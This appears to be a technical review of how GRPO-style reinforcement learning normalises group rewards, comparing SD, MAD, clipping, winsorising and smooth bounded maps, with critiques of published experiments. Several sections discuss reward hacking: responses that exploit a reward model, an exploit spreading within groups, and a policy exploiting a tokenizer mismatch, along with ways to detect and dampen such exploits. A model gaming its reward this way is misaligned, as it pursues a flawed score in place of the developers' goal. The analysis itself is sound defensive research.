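In small groups, the interquartile range depends heavily on how quartiles are defined. *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) mentions that R's quantile function offers nine definitions. For the judge's grades, linear interpolation gives an interquartile range of 0.25, splitting the group into halves and taking the median of each gives 0.5, and using only observed values gives 1. The advantages therefore differ by up to a factor of four, depending on the definition.

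Rousseeuw and Croux proposed two alternatives to the MAD in 1993, $S_n$ and $Q_n$, neither of which requires an estimate of the centre. $S_n$ finds each value's median distance to the others and takes the median of the results. $Q_n$ sorts the distances between all pairs and takes the one about a quarter of the way up. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) describes both as more efficient than the MAD. *Exact Online $Q_n$ Estimation* (2026) reports that $Q_n$ has an efficiency of 82.3% for large normal samples and tolerates close to 50% bad values.

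Neither $S_n$ nor $Q_n$ helps with ties. The five 7s among the judge's grades form ten pairs at distance zero. In a group of eight, $Q_n$ is the tenth smallest of 28 distances, so it is zero, and $S_n$ is also zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, $Q_n$ does even worse than the MAD, because an equal split of eight has twelve pairs at distance zero, so $Q_n$ is zero. In a group of three, $Q_n$ is proportional to the smaller gap, as the MAD is.

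The Shamos estimator, which Park and colleagues studied alongside the MAD, seems a better compromise for groups of eight. It is the median distance between pairs of rewards, multiplied by 1.048. In large normal samples its efficiency is 86%, and in a group of eight it withstands two extreme rewards, compared with three for the MAD. It is zero only when at least six of the eight rewards are equal. In the example group it gives a scale of 0.31, with or without the extreme reward. In the simulation with ten groups of five, its error was 13% without the shift and 16% with the largest shift, lower than the MAD's in both cases. However, it withstands no extreme rewards in groups of three or four. It also tends to be too high in small samples, again by a constant factor. None of the training experiments described here used it.

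For graded rewards in groups of eight or more, the MAD or the Shamos estimator with a floor large enough to matter seems the most defensible choice. With right-or-wrong rewards, the floor would set the scale in nearly every group, so there is no reason to compute a MAD.

### The substitution test in AGPO

*AGPO* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct published test of the MAD as a scale. Adaptive Group Policy Optimization (AGPO) modifies GRPO by adjusting PPO's clipping range for the probability ratio and the sampling temperature during training. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with eight rollouts per prompt and three random seeds. They then repeated the training, keeping the mean as the centre but replacing the SD with either 1.4826 times the MAD or the interquartile range divided by 1.349.

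| | SD | MAD | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 67.3 ± 0.3 | 67.5 ± 0.3 | 67.4 ± 0.3 |
| MATH accuracy (%) | 40.5 ± 0.4 | 40.7 ± 0.3 | 40.6 ± 0.3 |
| MMLU-STEM accuracy (%) | 58.1 ± 0.2 | 58.2 ± 0.2 | 58.2 ± 0.2 |
| CodeContests score (%) | 17.3 ± 0.3 | 17.4 ± 0.2 | 17.4 ± 0.3 |
| Divergence from the reference model | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Steps that hit the clipping bounds (%) | 12.1 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
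| Variance of the gradient's length, relative to the SD version | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Every accuracy is within 0.2 points of the SD version's, which is less than the variation between seeds. Hu and colleagues conclude that the robust scales are slightly more stable when rewards are right-or-wrong or heavy-tailed. The stability figures favour the robust scales, but the cause is unclear. AGPO uses the same measure of spread to scale advantages and to set its clipping range and temperature, so replacing the SD changed all three.

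The bigger difficulty is that the MAD can be zero. Most of the rewards were 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and the formula adds only $10^{-8}$ to the scale. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the MAD is zero in 72% of the groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In those groups, the advantages of a right and a wrong answer should differ by 100 million, compared with about 2 when scaled by the SD. The paper describes no special treatment of such groups. It sets its skewness measure to zero when the spread is below $10^{-6}$, but that rule doesn't apply to the advantages.

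Training might survive such advantages, because the runs rescaled any gradient longer than 1.0 to that length. But the reported 12% fall in the variance of the gradient's length is hard to explain. The variance should have risen by many orders of magnitude if it was measured before the rescaling, or fallen almost to zero if it was measured afterwards, since nearly every gradient would then have had length 1.0.

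In another of the paper's experiments, removing the measure of spread from the clipping and temperature rules lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH, and raised the share of steps that hit the clipping bounds by 4.2 points. A MAD that is zero in most groups should have had a similar effect, because it provides almost no information about spread. Yet with the MAD, accuracy rose slightly and fewer steps hit the bounds. Perhaps the software had an undocumented fallback, or partial credit made the rewards more varied than the description suggests. In either case, the results can't be read as evidence for the published formula.

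The absolute scores are also low. With ordinary GRPO, the 14-billion-parameter model in *AGPO* reached 65.6% on GSM8K, while Kim's newer 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 84.5%. Hu and colleagues don't report their model's accuracy before training, so their tables don't show how much any version of the algorithm improved it. After GRPO training, a majority vote over four samples scored 87.1%, more than 20 points above the single greedy answer. Such a large gap suggests that the greedy evaluation may have been failing for reasons unrelated to mathematics, such as faulty answer extraction.

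Every reward in the experiment lay between 0 and 1, with no outlier like a 9.0 among scores of about 1. Even if the MAD worked as described, the experiment would only test whether it does harm when there are no extreme rewards.

### Other uses of the MAD in GRPO

The description of MC-GRPO has the same gap. Kim's formula adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the MAD, but the paper doesn't give its value or mention a special case for when the MAD is zero. Each group has an odd number of rewards, so if every reward is either 0 or 2, the MAD is zero in every group.

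This may have been harmless in those runs. If the MAD is zero in every group, each minority response gets an advantage of $2/\varepsilon$ or $-2/\varepsilon$, and AdamW largely cancels the factor of $1/\varepsilon$ because all groups share it. The update is then close to median-centring with no scaling, except that the penalty for drifting from the reference model becomes negligible. That would fit the finding that median-centring helped about as much in the variant without normalisation.

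On GSM8K, the partial credit of 1.5 would make the weights uneven. In a group of three with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, the MAD is 0.5 and the advantages are 1, 0 and −3. With rewards of 2, 2 and 0 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −20,000. The first group, whose rewards are more informative, would have almost no influence on the update compared with the second. Anyone reusing the method should check how the released code handles a zero MAD before training on coarse rewards.

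*MAD GRPO*, a community article published on Hugging Face in January 2026, recommends the median and 1.4826 times the MAD as a general replacement for GRPO's mean and SD, but reports no experiments. Its main objection to GRPO is that nearly constant scores, similar responses, and coarse or saturated rewards can make the SD very small and the advantages very large. The MAD makes this problem worse, because in all three situations more than half the rewards can be identical while a few differ, and the MAD is then zero even though the SD is not.

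The article recommends a floor, although its formula adds a small constant to the MAD instead of setting a minimum. It also recommends capping advantages at a fixed limit. This would prevent extremely large advantages, but if the constant is tiny, the responses graded 8, 6 and 2 would all hit the limit. With a limit of 3, their advantages would be 3, −3 and −3, so a slightly weak response would be penalised as heavily as a very bad one.

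*CARE What Fails* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, mentions a variant of its method that centres rewards on a trimmed mean and scales them by the MAD. The method compares one correct response with several wrong ones. If the wrong ones have nearly equal rewards, the MAD measures only the small differences among them, and the correct response's advantage can become almost arbitrarily large. The ordinary SD suits such a group much better, because the outlying reward belongs to the response the method is meant to reinforce.

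## Limiting the weight of the extreme response itself

In the example group, the median and the MAD restore the differences among the seven ordinary responses but give the response with reward 9.0 an advantage of 26.1. Dividing by a larger scale would reduce that advantage, but it would also shrink the differences among the ordinary responses by the same factor.

Li and colleagues proved that no choice of scale avoids this trade-off if the method leaves the distances from the centre unchanged. A method that changes the extreme distance, before or after dividing by the scale, can limit the extreme response's weight and still preserve the contrast among the others.

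### What PPO's clip and gradient clipping do

Training software already contains two kinds of clipping, but neither solves this problem. PPO's clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is 1, so the advantage of 26.1 enters that update in full. On later updates the clip can stop a token's probability from being pushed up further, but it doesn't reverse an overshoot from the first update.

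Clipping protects even less against an extreme low reward. When the advantage is negative, the gradient stays active at every ratio above the lower limit and grows in proportion to the ratio. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) therefore sets upper and lower ratio limits for both signs of the advantage. These limits also have no effect when the ratio is 1, and the method still multiplies the clipped ratio by an advantage of any size.

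Gradient-norm clipping adds up the gradients from all prompts in a batch and, if the total is longer than a set limit, shrinks it to that length. In a batch with 63 clean groups and one copy of the example group, all scaled by the MAD, the one extreme response supplies 69% of the squared length of the batch's gradient, assuming that the responses' gradients have equal lengths and unrelated directions. Shrinking the total to its usual length then leaves every other response in the batch with 56% of its normal weight, or only 6% if the extreme reward is 90 instead of 9.0. Combining an unbounded advantage with gradient clipping therefore lets an extreme reward damage all 64 groups, rather than just one as under ordinary GRPO.

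### Clipping, winsorising and smooth maps

Advantage clipping caps advantages at a fixed limit after normalisation. It is useful only if the scale is robust. With the mean and SD, a limit of 2 lowers the extreme response's advantage from 2.64 to 2.00, but the SD has already shrunk the differences among the other advantages. With the median and MAD, a limit of 3 lowers the extreme response's advantage from 26.1 to 3 and leaves the seven ordinary ones unchanged. *MAD GRPO* recommends this combination but does not suggest a limit.

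Winsorising pulls any reward beyond a limit back to that limit, and the method then computes the mean and SD from the altered rewards. In the example group, limits set three scaled MADs on either side of the median are 0.36 and 2.14, so the 9.0 becomes 2.14. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns image generators, winsorises the reward differences between paired samples and then divides by the interquartile range, subject to a minimum value.

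A smooth bounded map has no sharp limit. Li and colleagues transform each distance $u$ from the centre with

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}$$

which is close to $u$ when $u$ is small compared with $\kappa$ and levels off at $\kappa$ or $-\kappa$. They then divide by the root-mean-square of the transformed distances. With the median as the centre and $\kappa = 1$, a distance of 0.35 becomes 0.33, while the extreme distance of 7.75 becomes 0.99. The scale is 0.397.

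| Rule | Reward 0.9 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 1.3 | Reward 1.5 | Reward 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, SD | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.26 | 2.64 |
| Mean, SD, clipped at ±2 | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.26 | 2.00 |
| Median, 1.4826 × MAD, clipped at ±3 | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| Winsorised at 3 scaled MADs, then mean, SD | −1.15 | −0.60 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 2.27 |
| Median, smooth map with $\kappa = 1$ | −0.83 | −0.37 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 2.50 |

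The gap between the advantages for 0.9 and 1.5 is 2.02 with the clipped MAD version, 1.65 with winsorising and 1.44 with the smooth map. The smooth map would give a gap of 2.61 in the clean group, so it keeps 55% of the contrast. It loses the rest because the extreme response, though limited, is still used to calculate the scale. The MAD version loses no contrast here, but the MAD is noisy in small groups and needs a floor for groups with many ties.

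Clipping and winsorising also erase the order of responses beyond the limit. The smooth map keeps their order, but makes the differences between them very small. For example, with $\kappa = 1$ and a centre of 1.25, rewards of 3.0 and 9.0 would have their distances from the centre mapped to 0.87 and 0.99.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits rewards with a sigmoid, the logistic function that links reward gaps to preference probabilities. The shaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the response to a reference response, averaged over several references. Once this probability is close to 1, a higher score barely raises the shaped reward. The slope and bounds of the sigmoid match those of a smooth map with $\kappa = 2$. With a reference score of 1.25, followed by GRPO's normalisation by mean and SD, the sigmoid gives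 the example group a gap of 0.85. That is better than 0.23, but a limit of 2 is loose for a group whose ordinary rewards span 0.6.

Some papers use "advantage clipping" for an operation that isn't meant to limit large advantages. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), it keeps the advantages of correct answers positive and those of wrong answers negative when length penalties would otherwise change their signs.

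### Exploits and rare successes

If the 9.0 comes from an exploit, a response that the reward model badly overrates, every rule in the table still gives that response the largest weight in its group. The smooth map lowers that weight only from 2.64 to 2.50. These rules protect what the model can learn from the other seven responses, but they do little to stop it from learning the exploit.

Lowering the extreme response's weight much further also lowers the weight of rare successes, because the rewards alone can't distinguish them from exploits. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any distribution of observed scores. The next table compares the example group with a group of one right answer (reward 1) and seven wrong ones (reward 0).

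| Rule | Advantage of the 9.0 | Lone right answer | Seven wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, SD | 2.64 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Median, MAD, clipped at ±3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Median, smooth map with $\kappa = 1$ | 2.50 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Winsorised at 3 scaled MADs | 2.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest and lowest reward replaced by their neighbours | 1.29 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth rule, another common form of winsorising, gives the extreme response no more credit than the second best, so it also discards a lone right answer. Winsorising at three scaled MADs discards it too, because the MAD of that group is zero and both limits equal the median. Setting a minimum distance between the limits and the median would prevent this.

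When the 9.0 is deserved, the smooth map does little harm within that group, since the best response still gets nearly the same weight. The harm appears over many groups, because training now follows the average of the transformed rewards. Suppose one way of answering always scores 1 above the centre, while another scores 10 above it a fifth of the time and at the centre otherwise. The second has the higher average, at 2 above the centre. After the smooth map with $\kappa = 1$, the first averages 0.71 and the second 0.20, so training favours the first. A developer wants this preference when the high scores are exploits, but it is harmful when the goal is an occasional brilliant answer.

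Robust rules can also protect an exploit that has spread. Suppose five of eight responses use it and score 9.0, while the other three score 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The median is then 9.0, so the ordinary responses are the outliers. The smooth map gives each of them an advantage of about −1.6, and the advantages for 0.9 and 1.5 differ by only 0.002, compared with 0.16 under the mean and SD. Using a bounded map therefore doesn't remove the need to monitor how common the extreme responses have become.

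Two methods for right-or-wrong rewards treat rare successes in opposite ways. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, multiply each token's probability ratio by its advantage and clip the product at $\pm\alpha$ inside the loss. They found that the product had a long tail of large positive values on hard prompts, which the model solved at most 30% of the time, and a long negative tail on easy prompts. They treat both tails as harmful and use the clip to make updates resemble those from prompts of medium difficulty. But with right-or-wrong rewards, the large values come mainly from rare successes and rare failures.

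Clipping inside the loss also removes all influence from a response beyond the limit, because a clipped value is constant and its gradient is zero. With $\alpha = 2$ and groups of eight, the first update would ignore a lone right answer. Huang and colleagues avoided this in their GRPO runs by using $\alpha = 2$ only with groups of four and $\alpha = 3$ with groups of eight, where advantages can't exceed 1.73 and 2.65 respectively. The product of ratio and advantage could then pass the limit only after the ratio had risen, so the method was in effect a ratio limit that was tighter for larger advantages. In a group of four, a lone right answer stops raising a token's probability once the token is 1.15 times as likely as at sampling, whereas each right answer in an evenly split group can keep raising it until the token is twice as likely.

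This version beat GRPO by 0.6 to 1.5 points on four models, measured by accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems at each run's best checkpoint. The method also replaces PPO's ratio limits, so the gain isn't evidence that large advantages were the problem. The convergence proofs cover a different rule, which shrinks all advantages at a state by the same factor and so preserves their proportions.

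*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a rare right answer deserves a larger update and that a fixed ratio limit cuts that update off too early. It adjusts the limit to the number of right answers in the group so that updates stay proportional to the advantage. This seems the better starting point when a reliable rule checks the answers, because a lone success is then probably real. The case for limiting large advantages is stronger with a learned reward model.

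### Choosing the limit

A limit on advantages has an effect only if some advantages can exceed it. *StructReward* (2026) divides by the SD in groups of eight and then clips at ±3, but no advantage in a group of that size can exceed 2.65, so the clip never changes anything. With this formula, a limit of 3 can matter only in groups of 11 or more, or in software that pools many steps, like Wang's.

A limit of about 3 is reasonable for advantages divided by the scaled MAD. If the scale were known exactly and the rewards were normal, 0.3% of responses would exceed this limit. The share will be higher in groups of eight, because the MAD is sometimes far too small by chance. The share of clipped responses and their texts belong in the training log. If the share rises during training, the policy may have found an exploit.

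For the smooth map, $\kappa$ has to be larger than the ordinary distances from the centre but not much larger. Suppose the ordinary rewards have a spread of $s$ and one reward is so far away that its transformed distance is about $\kappa$. The mean of the squared transformed distances is then roughly $((G-1)s^2 + \kappa^2)/G$, so the share of the clean contrast that survives is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{G}{G - 1 + (\kappa/s)^2}}$$

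A small $\kappa$ keeps more of the contrast in a contaminated group, but in every group it compresses the distances of responses that are good or bad without being extreme.

| $\kappa$ in units of the clean SD | Contrast kept, group of 8 | Contrast kept, group of 16 | Reduction of a distance of 2 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 92% | 29% |
| 3 | 71% | 82% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 63% | 7% |
| 10 | 27% | 37% | 2% |

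A sensible first choice for $\kappa$ seems to be about three times the typical SD within a group. A developer can estimate that SD by taking the median of the SDs from a few thousand logged groups, which a minority of contaminated groups can't move far. The SD of all rewards pooled would be a poor guide because it includes differences between prompts. For rewards from a rule with a known range, Li and colleagues suggest setting $\kappa$ above that range so that the map barely changes the rewards.

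One $\kappa$ won't suit every prompt. The earlier example of how two clusters can look like outliers had five rewards around 0 and three of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. Normalising by the mean and SD gives the best and worst of the three good responses advantages that differ by 0.10. With $\kappa = 1$, the difference is 0.005, so the model learns to write responses like those three but learns almost nothing about which is best.

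### The reward side of RoVR-GSPO

Li and colleagues built the smooth map into RoVR-GSPO. Its parent method, GSPO, normalises rewards within a group as GRPO does but uses one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token. RoVR-GSPO changes both the rewards' normalisation and the calculation of that ratio. On the reward side it works as follows:

1. Split the group's rewards into blocks of nearly equal size.
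2. Find a robust centre for each block with an M-estimator (explained below).
3. Take the median of the block centres and adjust it slightly, using how the block centres are spread around it.
4. Subtract this overall centre from every reward and apply the smooth map to the result.
5. Divide by the root-mean-square of the transformed values, with a small constant to prevent division by zero.

An M-estimator chooses the centre that minimises the total penalty on its distances from the rewards. Squared distance gives the mean, and absolute distance gives the median. RoVR-GSPO uses $\sqrt{1 + (u/c)^2} - 1$, which behaves like the square for small distances and like the absolute distance for large ones, so the pull of any single reward on the centre is bounded. In the example group, with $c = 1$ and only one block, the centre is 1.35, compared with a median of 1.25 and a mean of 2.175.

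The blocks come from an older estimator, the median of means, which averages the values within each block and takes the median of those averages. This estimator fails when bad values are spread over most blocks, since each bad value distorts its block's average. RoVR-GSPO addresses that weakness with robust block centres. The adjustment in the third step recovers some of the precision lost by taking the median of the blocks.

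In groups of ordinary size, the blocks seem unnecessary. To withstand both one entirely bad block and one bad value in each of the others, the method needs at least nine rewards. Li and colleagues also compared the centres in simulations with 128 values in eight blocks. They shifted 16 values by 8 SDs, either spread over all blocks or placed in one. The table gives the variance on clean normal data and the typical error after each kind of shift.

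| Centre | Variance, clean data | Error, bad values spread out | Error, bad values in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-estimator without blocks | 0.0081 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Median of means | 0.0103 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| RoVR | 0.0086 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The mean had a variance of 0.0076. RoVR beats the plain M-estimator only when the bad values all fall in one block, which there is no reason to expect when software assigns responses to blocks at random. For a group of 8 or 16, a plain M-estimator, or just the median, should work about as well as RoVR for estimating the centre.

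### The contamination test

Li and colleagues also tested the smooth map on the 5,000 saved groups of 16 described earlier. After the largest shift, 16 times the SD of all saved rewards, the robust centre with the smooth map retained 0.520 of the clean contrast, compared with 0.036 for the standard formula and 0.035 for the robust centre alone. With the map, the scale grew by a factor of only 1.9.

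The result barely depends on the size of the shift, because even a quarter of that shift brings the reward close to the map's limit. At that smaller shift, the map retained 0.529 of the contrast. The researchers used $\kappa = 1$, about six times the typical within-group SD of 0.165, and for groups of 16 the approximate formula above then predicts a similar value, 0.56. A $\kappa$ of 0.5 should have preserved about 0.8, but they report only $\kappa = 1$.

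The test did not include the median with the MAD, advantage clipping or winsorising. The MAD would probably have retained nearly all the contrast, since one reward in 16 can hardly move it, but without a subsequent clip it would also have given the shifted response an advantage of the order of 100. The test therefore shows that the smooth map does what its formula implies, but not that it is better than a clipped MAD.

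### Training results

Li and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and three runs per setting. One reward came from a rule that checked answers and the other from InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, a learned reward model. RoVR-GSPO had a higher average than GSPO in all 20 combinations of model, reward and test set. The mean gains over five test sets, in percentage points, were:

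| Model | Rule reward | InternLM2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.08 | 3.97 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.27 | 1.96 |

The larger gains with the learned reward come mostly from AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems. On the other three test sets, which are larger, the average gain for Qwen was 2.8 points with the rule and 1.9 with InternLM2, and for OLMo it was 0.7 and 0.8. If extreme scores were causing harm, we would expect the method to help more with a learned reward, but there is no sign of this on the larger test sets.

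The full method also changes the probability ratios, so these results can't be credited to the reward side. An ablation with Qwen and the InternLM2 reward separates the two:

| Gain over GSPO (points) | MATH500 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward side only | 0.20 | 2.08 | −0.63 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratio side only | 0.00 | 2.34 | 0.61 | 5.55 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
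| Both | 1.27 | 3.55 | 0.86 | 6.67 | 7.50 | 3.97 |

The reward side alone adds 1.00 point on average, nearly all of it from Gaokao and AIME. The Gaokao gain is large compared with the variation between runs, but the AIME gain is one more problem solved out of 30. Changing only the ratios, which leaves every extreme reward in place, adds more than twice as much. The reward side may help more when combined with the ratio change, since the full method beats the ratio side alone by an average of 1.77 points. However, AMC, which has 40 problems, accounts for 5.0 of the 8.9 points gained in total across the benchmarks.

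A little evidence comes from tasks other than mathematics. One test used summaries of government reports, with a learned factuality score as the reward and groups of eight. The full method raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from 0.309 to 0.333 for Qwen and from 0.552 to 0.553 for OLMo. In a test of tool-call annotation, the best score among four validations rose from 1.924 to 2.009. Each result comes from a single run per method and again includes the effect of the changes to the ratios.

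### Using a second score

To treat exploits and rare successes differently, a method needs information beyond the reward. Tian and colleagues, in a paper with the same lead authors as RoVR-GSPO, score every response twice. If the training score is much higher than the second score, the response gets a reliability weight below 1. The method uses these weights to fit each group's centre with an M-estimator and again to compute the advantages. A response's advantage can never exceed its weight.

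A reliability weight has to be applied before the centre and the scale are computed. If a developer instead multiplied the extreme response's ordinary GRPO advantage by 0.1, that advantage would fall from 2.64 to 0.26, but the other seven responses would keep their distorted advantages and a gap of 0.23.

Tian and colleagues tested this on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini's rubric-based grades as the training reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the second score without seeing the rubric. A response kept its full weight if the first score exceeded the second by no more than about 0.16, and at a difference of 0.3 its weight fell to 7%. A third judge not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the trained models at 0.317 with the new method and 0.271 with GRPO. The training reward was slightly lower with the new method, at 0.549 against 0.564.

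That pattern is a good sign, because the model improved on an outside measure without a higher training reward. But the comparison covers only one checkpoint, and GRPO did not use the second judge. Averaging the two judges' scores might have produced much of the gain.

A second experiment is weaker evidence for the normalisation. In it, ordinary GRPO exploited a mismatch between the vocabularies of the policy and the reward model, and its responses grew to the maximum length. The new method avoided this, but it also used a different reward, computed from correctly decoded text. The average reliability weight never fell below 0.98, so the corrected reward probably explains most of the difference.

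## Simpler changes to the scale: dropping it, pooling it or using ranks

Dividing by the group's SD also causes trouble in the opposite situation, when all the rewards are nearly equal. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The SDs are 0.408 and 0.041, so after the division both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A difference of 0.05, which may be only scoring error, then moves the model as far as a difference of 0.5.

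The MAD has the same problem. It is also ten times smaller in the second group, so when it is multiplied by 1.4826, both groups get advantages of −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Any scale that shrinks in proportion to the distances between rewards has this problem. Replacing the SD with the MAD protects a run against extreme rewards but not against near-ties, where the MAD is often worse than the SD.

### How near-ties amplify scoring noise

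Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the problem with a simple model in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. A response's reward is its true quality plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards in a group is then roughly the variance of true quality plus $\tau^2$. Dividing by the SD gives every group the same total squared advantage, however much of the variance comes from error.

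Suppose the errors in the reward have an SD of 0.1. They account for 4% of the squared advantages on a prompt where true quality has an SD of 0.5, and 80% on a prompt where it has an SD of 0.05, yet GRPO gives both prompts the same total weight. Without dividing by the SD, the errors would remain but would be the same size for both prompts.

Weng and colleagues measured the noise in a judge model's scores by having it score each response ten times, using 100 prompts with 16 saved responses each. On average, 18.6% of advantages changed sign between scorings. The figure fell to 11.8% when the reward also included programs that checked explicit requirements, such as a word limit. On these prompts, some responses broke such requirements and others didn't, so the checks contributed more than they would on a typical prompt.

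A different scale could not have prevented these changes of sign, because the sign depends only on the centre. The scale determines how much weight a response with the wrong sign gets. Repeated scoring reveals only the randomness in a judge's scores. A learned reward model normally returns the same score every time, so finding its errors requires another method, such as rescoring with a second model.

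### Subtracting the mean without dividing

The simplest change is to stop dividing by the scale. Dr. GRPO, which Kim used as one of the base methods for median-centring, does this. *Range-GRPO* (2026), whose method of comparing rewards in pairs builds on Dr. GRPO, notes that Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length. Comparing GRPO with the full Dr. GRPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

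When the scale is dropped, rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give advantages of −0.05, 0 and 0.05, a tenth of those for rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In the example group, the gap between the advantages for rewards of 0.9 and 1.5 is 0.60, the same as in the clean group, so the extreme reward no longer shrinks it. The extreme reward still raises the mean enough that all seven ordinary responses have negative advantages.

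But dropping the scale leaves the extreme response with its full weight of 6.83. In a batch with 63 clean groups and one copy of the example group, that one response supplies 58% of the squared length of the batch gradient, if the responses' gradients have equal lengths and unrelated directions. Gradient-norm clipping would shrink the contributions of the clean groups too. Dropping the scale is safer when the rewards have a narrow range or the software limits them first.

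Dropping the scale also makes the size of the update depend on the units of the reward. With AdamW, this mostly affects the balance between the reward term and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as the factor 1.4826 does. Weng and colleagues multiplied the centred rewards by 6 to keep the advantages about as large as with the usual normalisation. The advantages equal GRPO's in a group with an SD of about 0.167, and are smaller in groups with less spread and larger in groups with more.

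Even rewards between 0 and 1 can then produce a large advantage. If one of 16 responses scores 1 and the rest score 0, the multiplier gives that response an advantage of 5.6, compared with 3.87 under GRPO.

### Training with and without the SD

The best evidence on preference rewards comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues, who were developing DARLING, a method that rewards responses for being both good and different from one another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled eight rollouts per prompt and scored them with Athene-RM-8B, a learned reward model.

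They tested three rewards, each with and without division by the SD. The first was the reward model's score alone. The second was that score multiplied by a measure of how many four-word sequences in a response were absent from the other responses. The third was the score multiplied by the share of the other responses that a classifier judged to differ in meaning. The third reward without division by the SD is DARLING.

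| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with SD → without | ArenaHard creative writing, with → without | Distinct answers, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Times unusual wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Times difference in meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

In both quality benchmarks, GPT-4o compared the model's responses with those of a reference model, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length. The last column shows the number of different meanings among the model's repeated answers to the same prompt. With two further measures included, the version without the SD did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

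This is useful evidence because GPT-4o played no part in the training reward. But the researchers trained only one model per setting. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the difference between two independent win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The three gains of 3.5 to 5.3 points are 1.4 to 2.1 times that standard error. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, but it wouldn't capture variation between training runs.

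The cause of the gains is also uncertain. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute them to less amplification of noise, but they didn't measure the noise in the scores or check whether the groups with small SDs caused the harm. They don't report rescaling the advantages to keep their size the same after removing the division. If the scores in a typical group had an SD below 1, removing the division weakened the reward term relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. A model that drifts less may keep more of its original diversity, which was 5.28 distinct answers before training. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, this effect was probably small.

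These runs are mildly reassuring for a developer worried about extreme rewards. The reward model's scores had no fixed range, and without dividing by the SD, any extreme score would have entered the update at full size. The runs still went better without the division. Either extreme scores were rare, or something else in the training software limited their effect.

The same paper repeats the test on mathematics, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rewards of 0 and 1. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, single-attempt accuracy was 23.4% with the SD and 23.5% without. With or without the SD, 53.4% of problems were solved at least once in 128 attempts. The paper explains that these rewards contain no noise to amplify. A simpler explanation is that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, the SDs of groups with both right and wrong answers differ by a factor of 1.5 at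 most, so dividing by them changes the relative weight of prompts very little. The result doesn't show that dividing by the SD is harmless for noise-free rewards with a wider range.

**Rubric-based rewards.** Weng and colleagues tested dividing by the SD on a reward between 0 and 1 that combined a judge's grades on a list of criteria for each prompt, an overall grade and the programmed checks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice with the same settings, except that one run used the usual normalisation and the other multiplied the centred rewards by 6 instead. The two runs looked alike early on, but the run without the SD later improved faster, both in training reward and on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and it reached a higher peak.

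The multiplier makes this comparison fairer than most. However, the paper presents it as a diagnostic and uses a different judge from the main experiments. It also shows smoothed curves without final scores or repeated runs. All the main experiments left out the SD, so their good results don't show whether leaving it out helped.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They report that dividing by the SD made responses longer and lowered final performance, and they left it out of their main runs.

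This reward gave 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 for a correct answer. It involved no learned scores, so noise from a reward model can't be the explanation. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, but three have correct formatting, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 and the last one −1.73. In a group with rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the correct answer gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation makes formatting count as much as solving the puzzle, although its reward is only a ninth as large.

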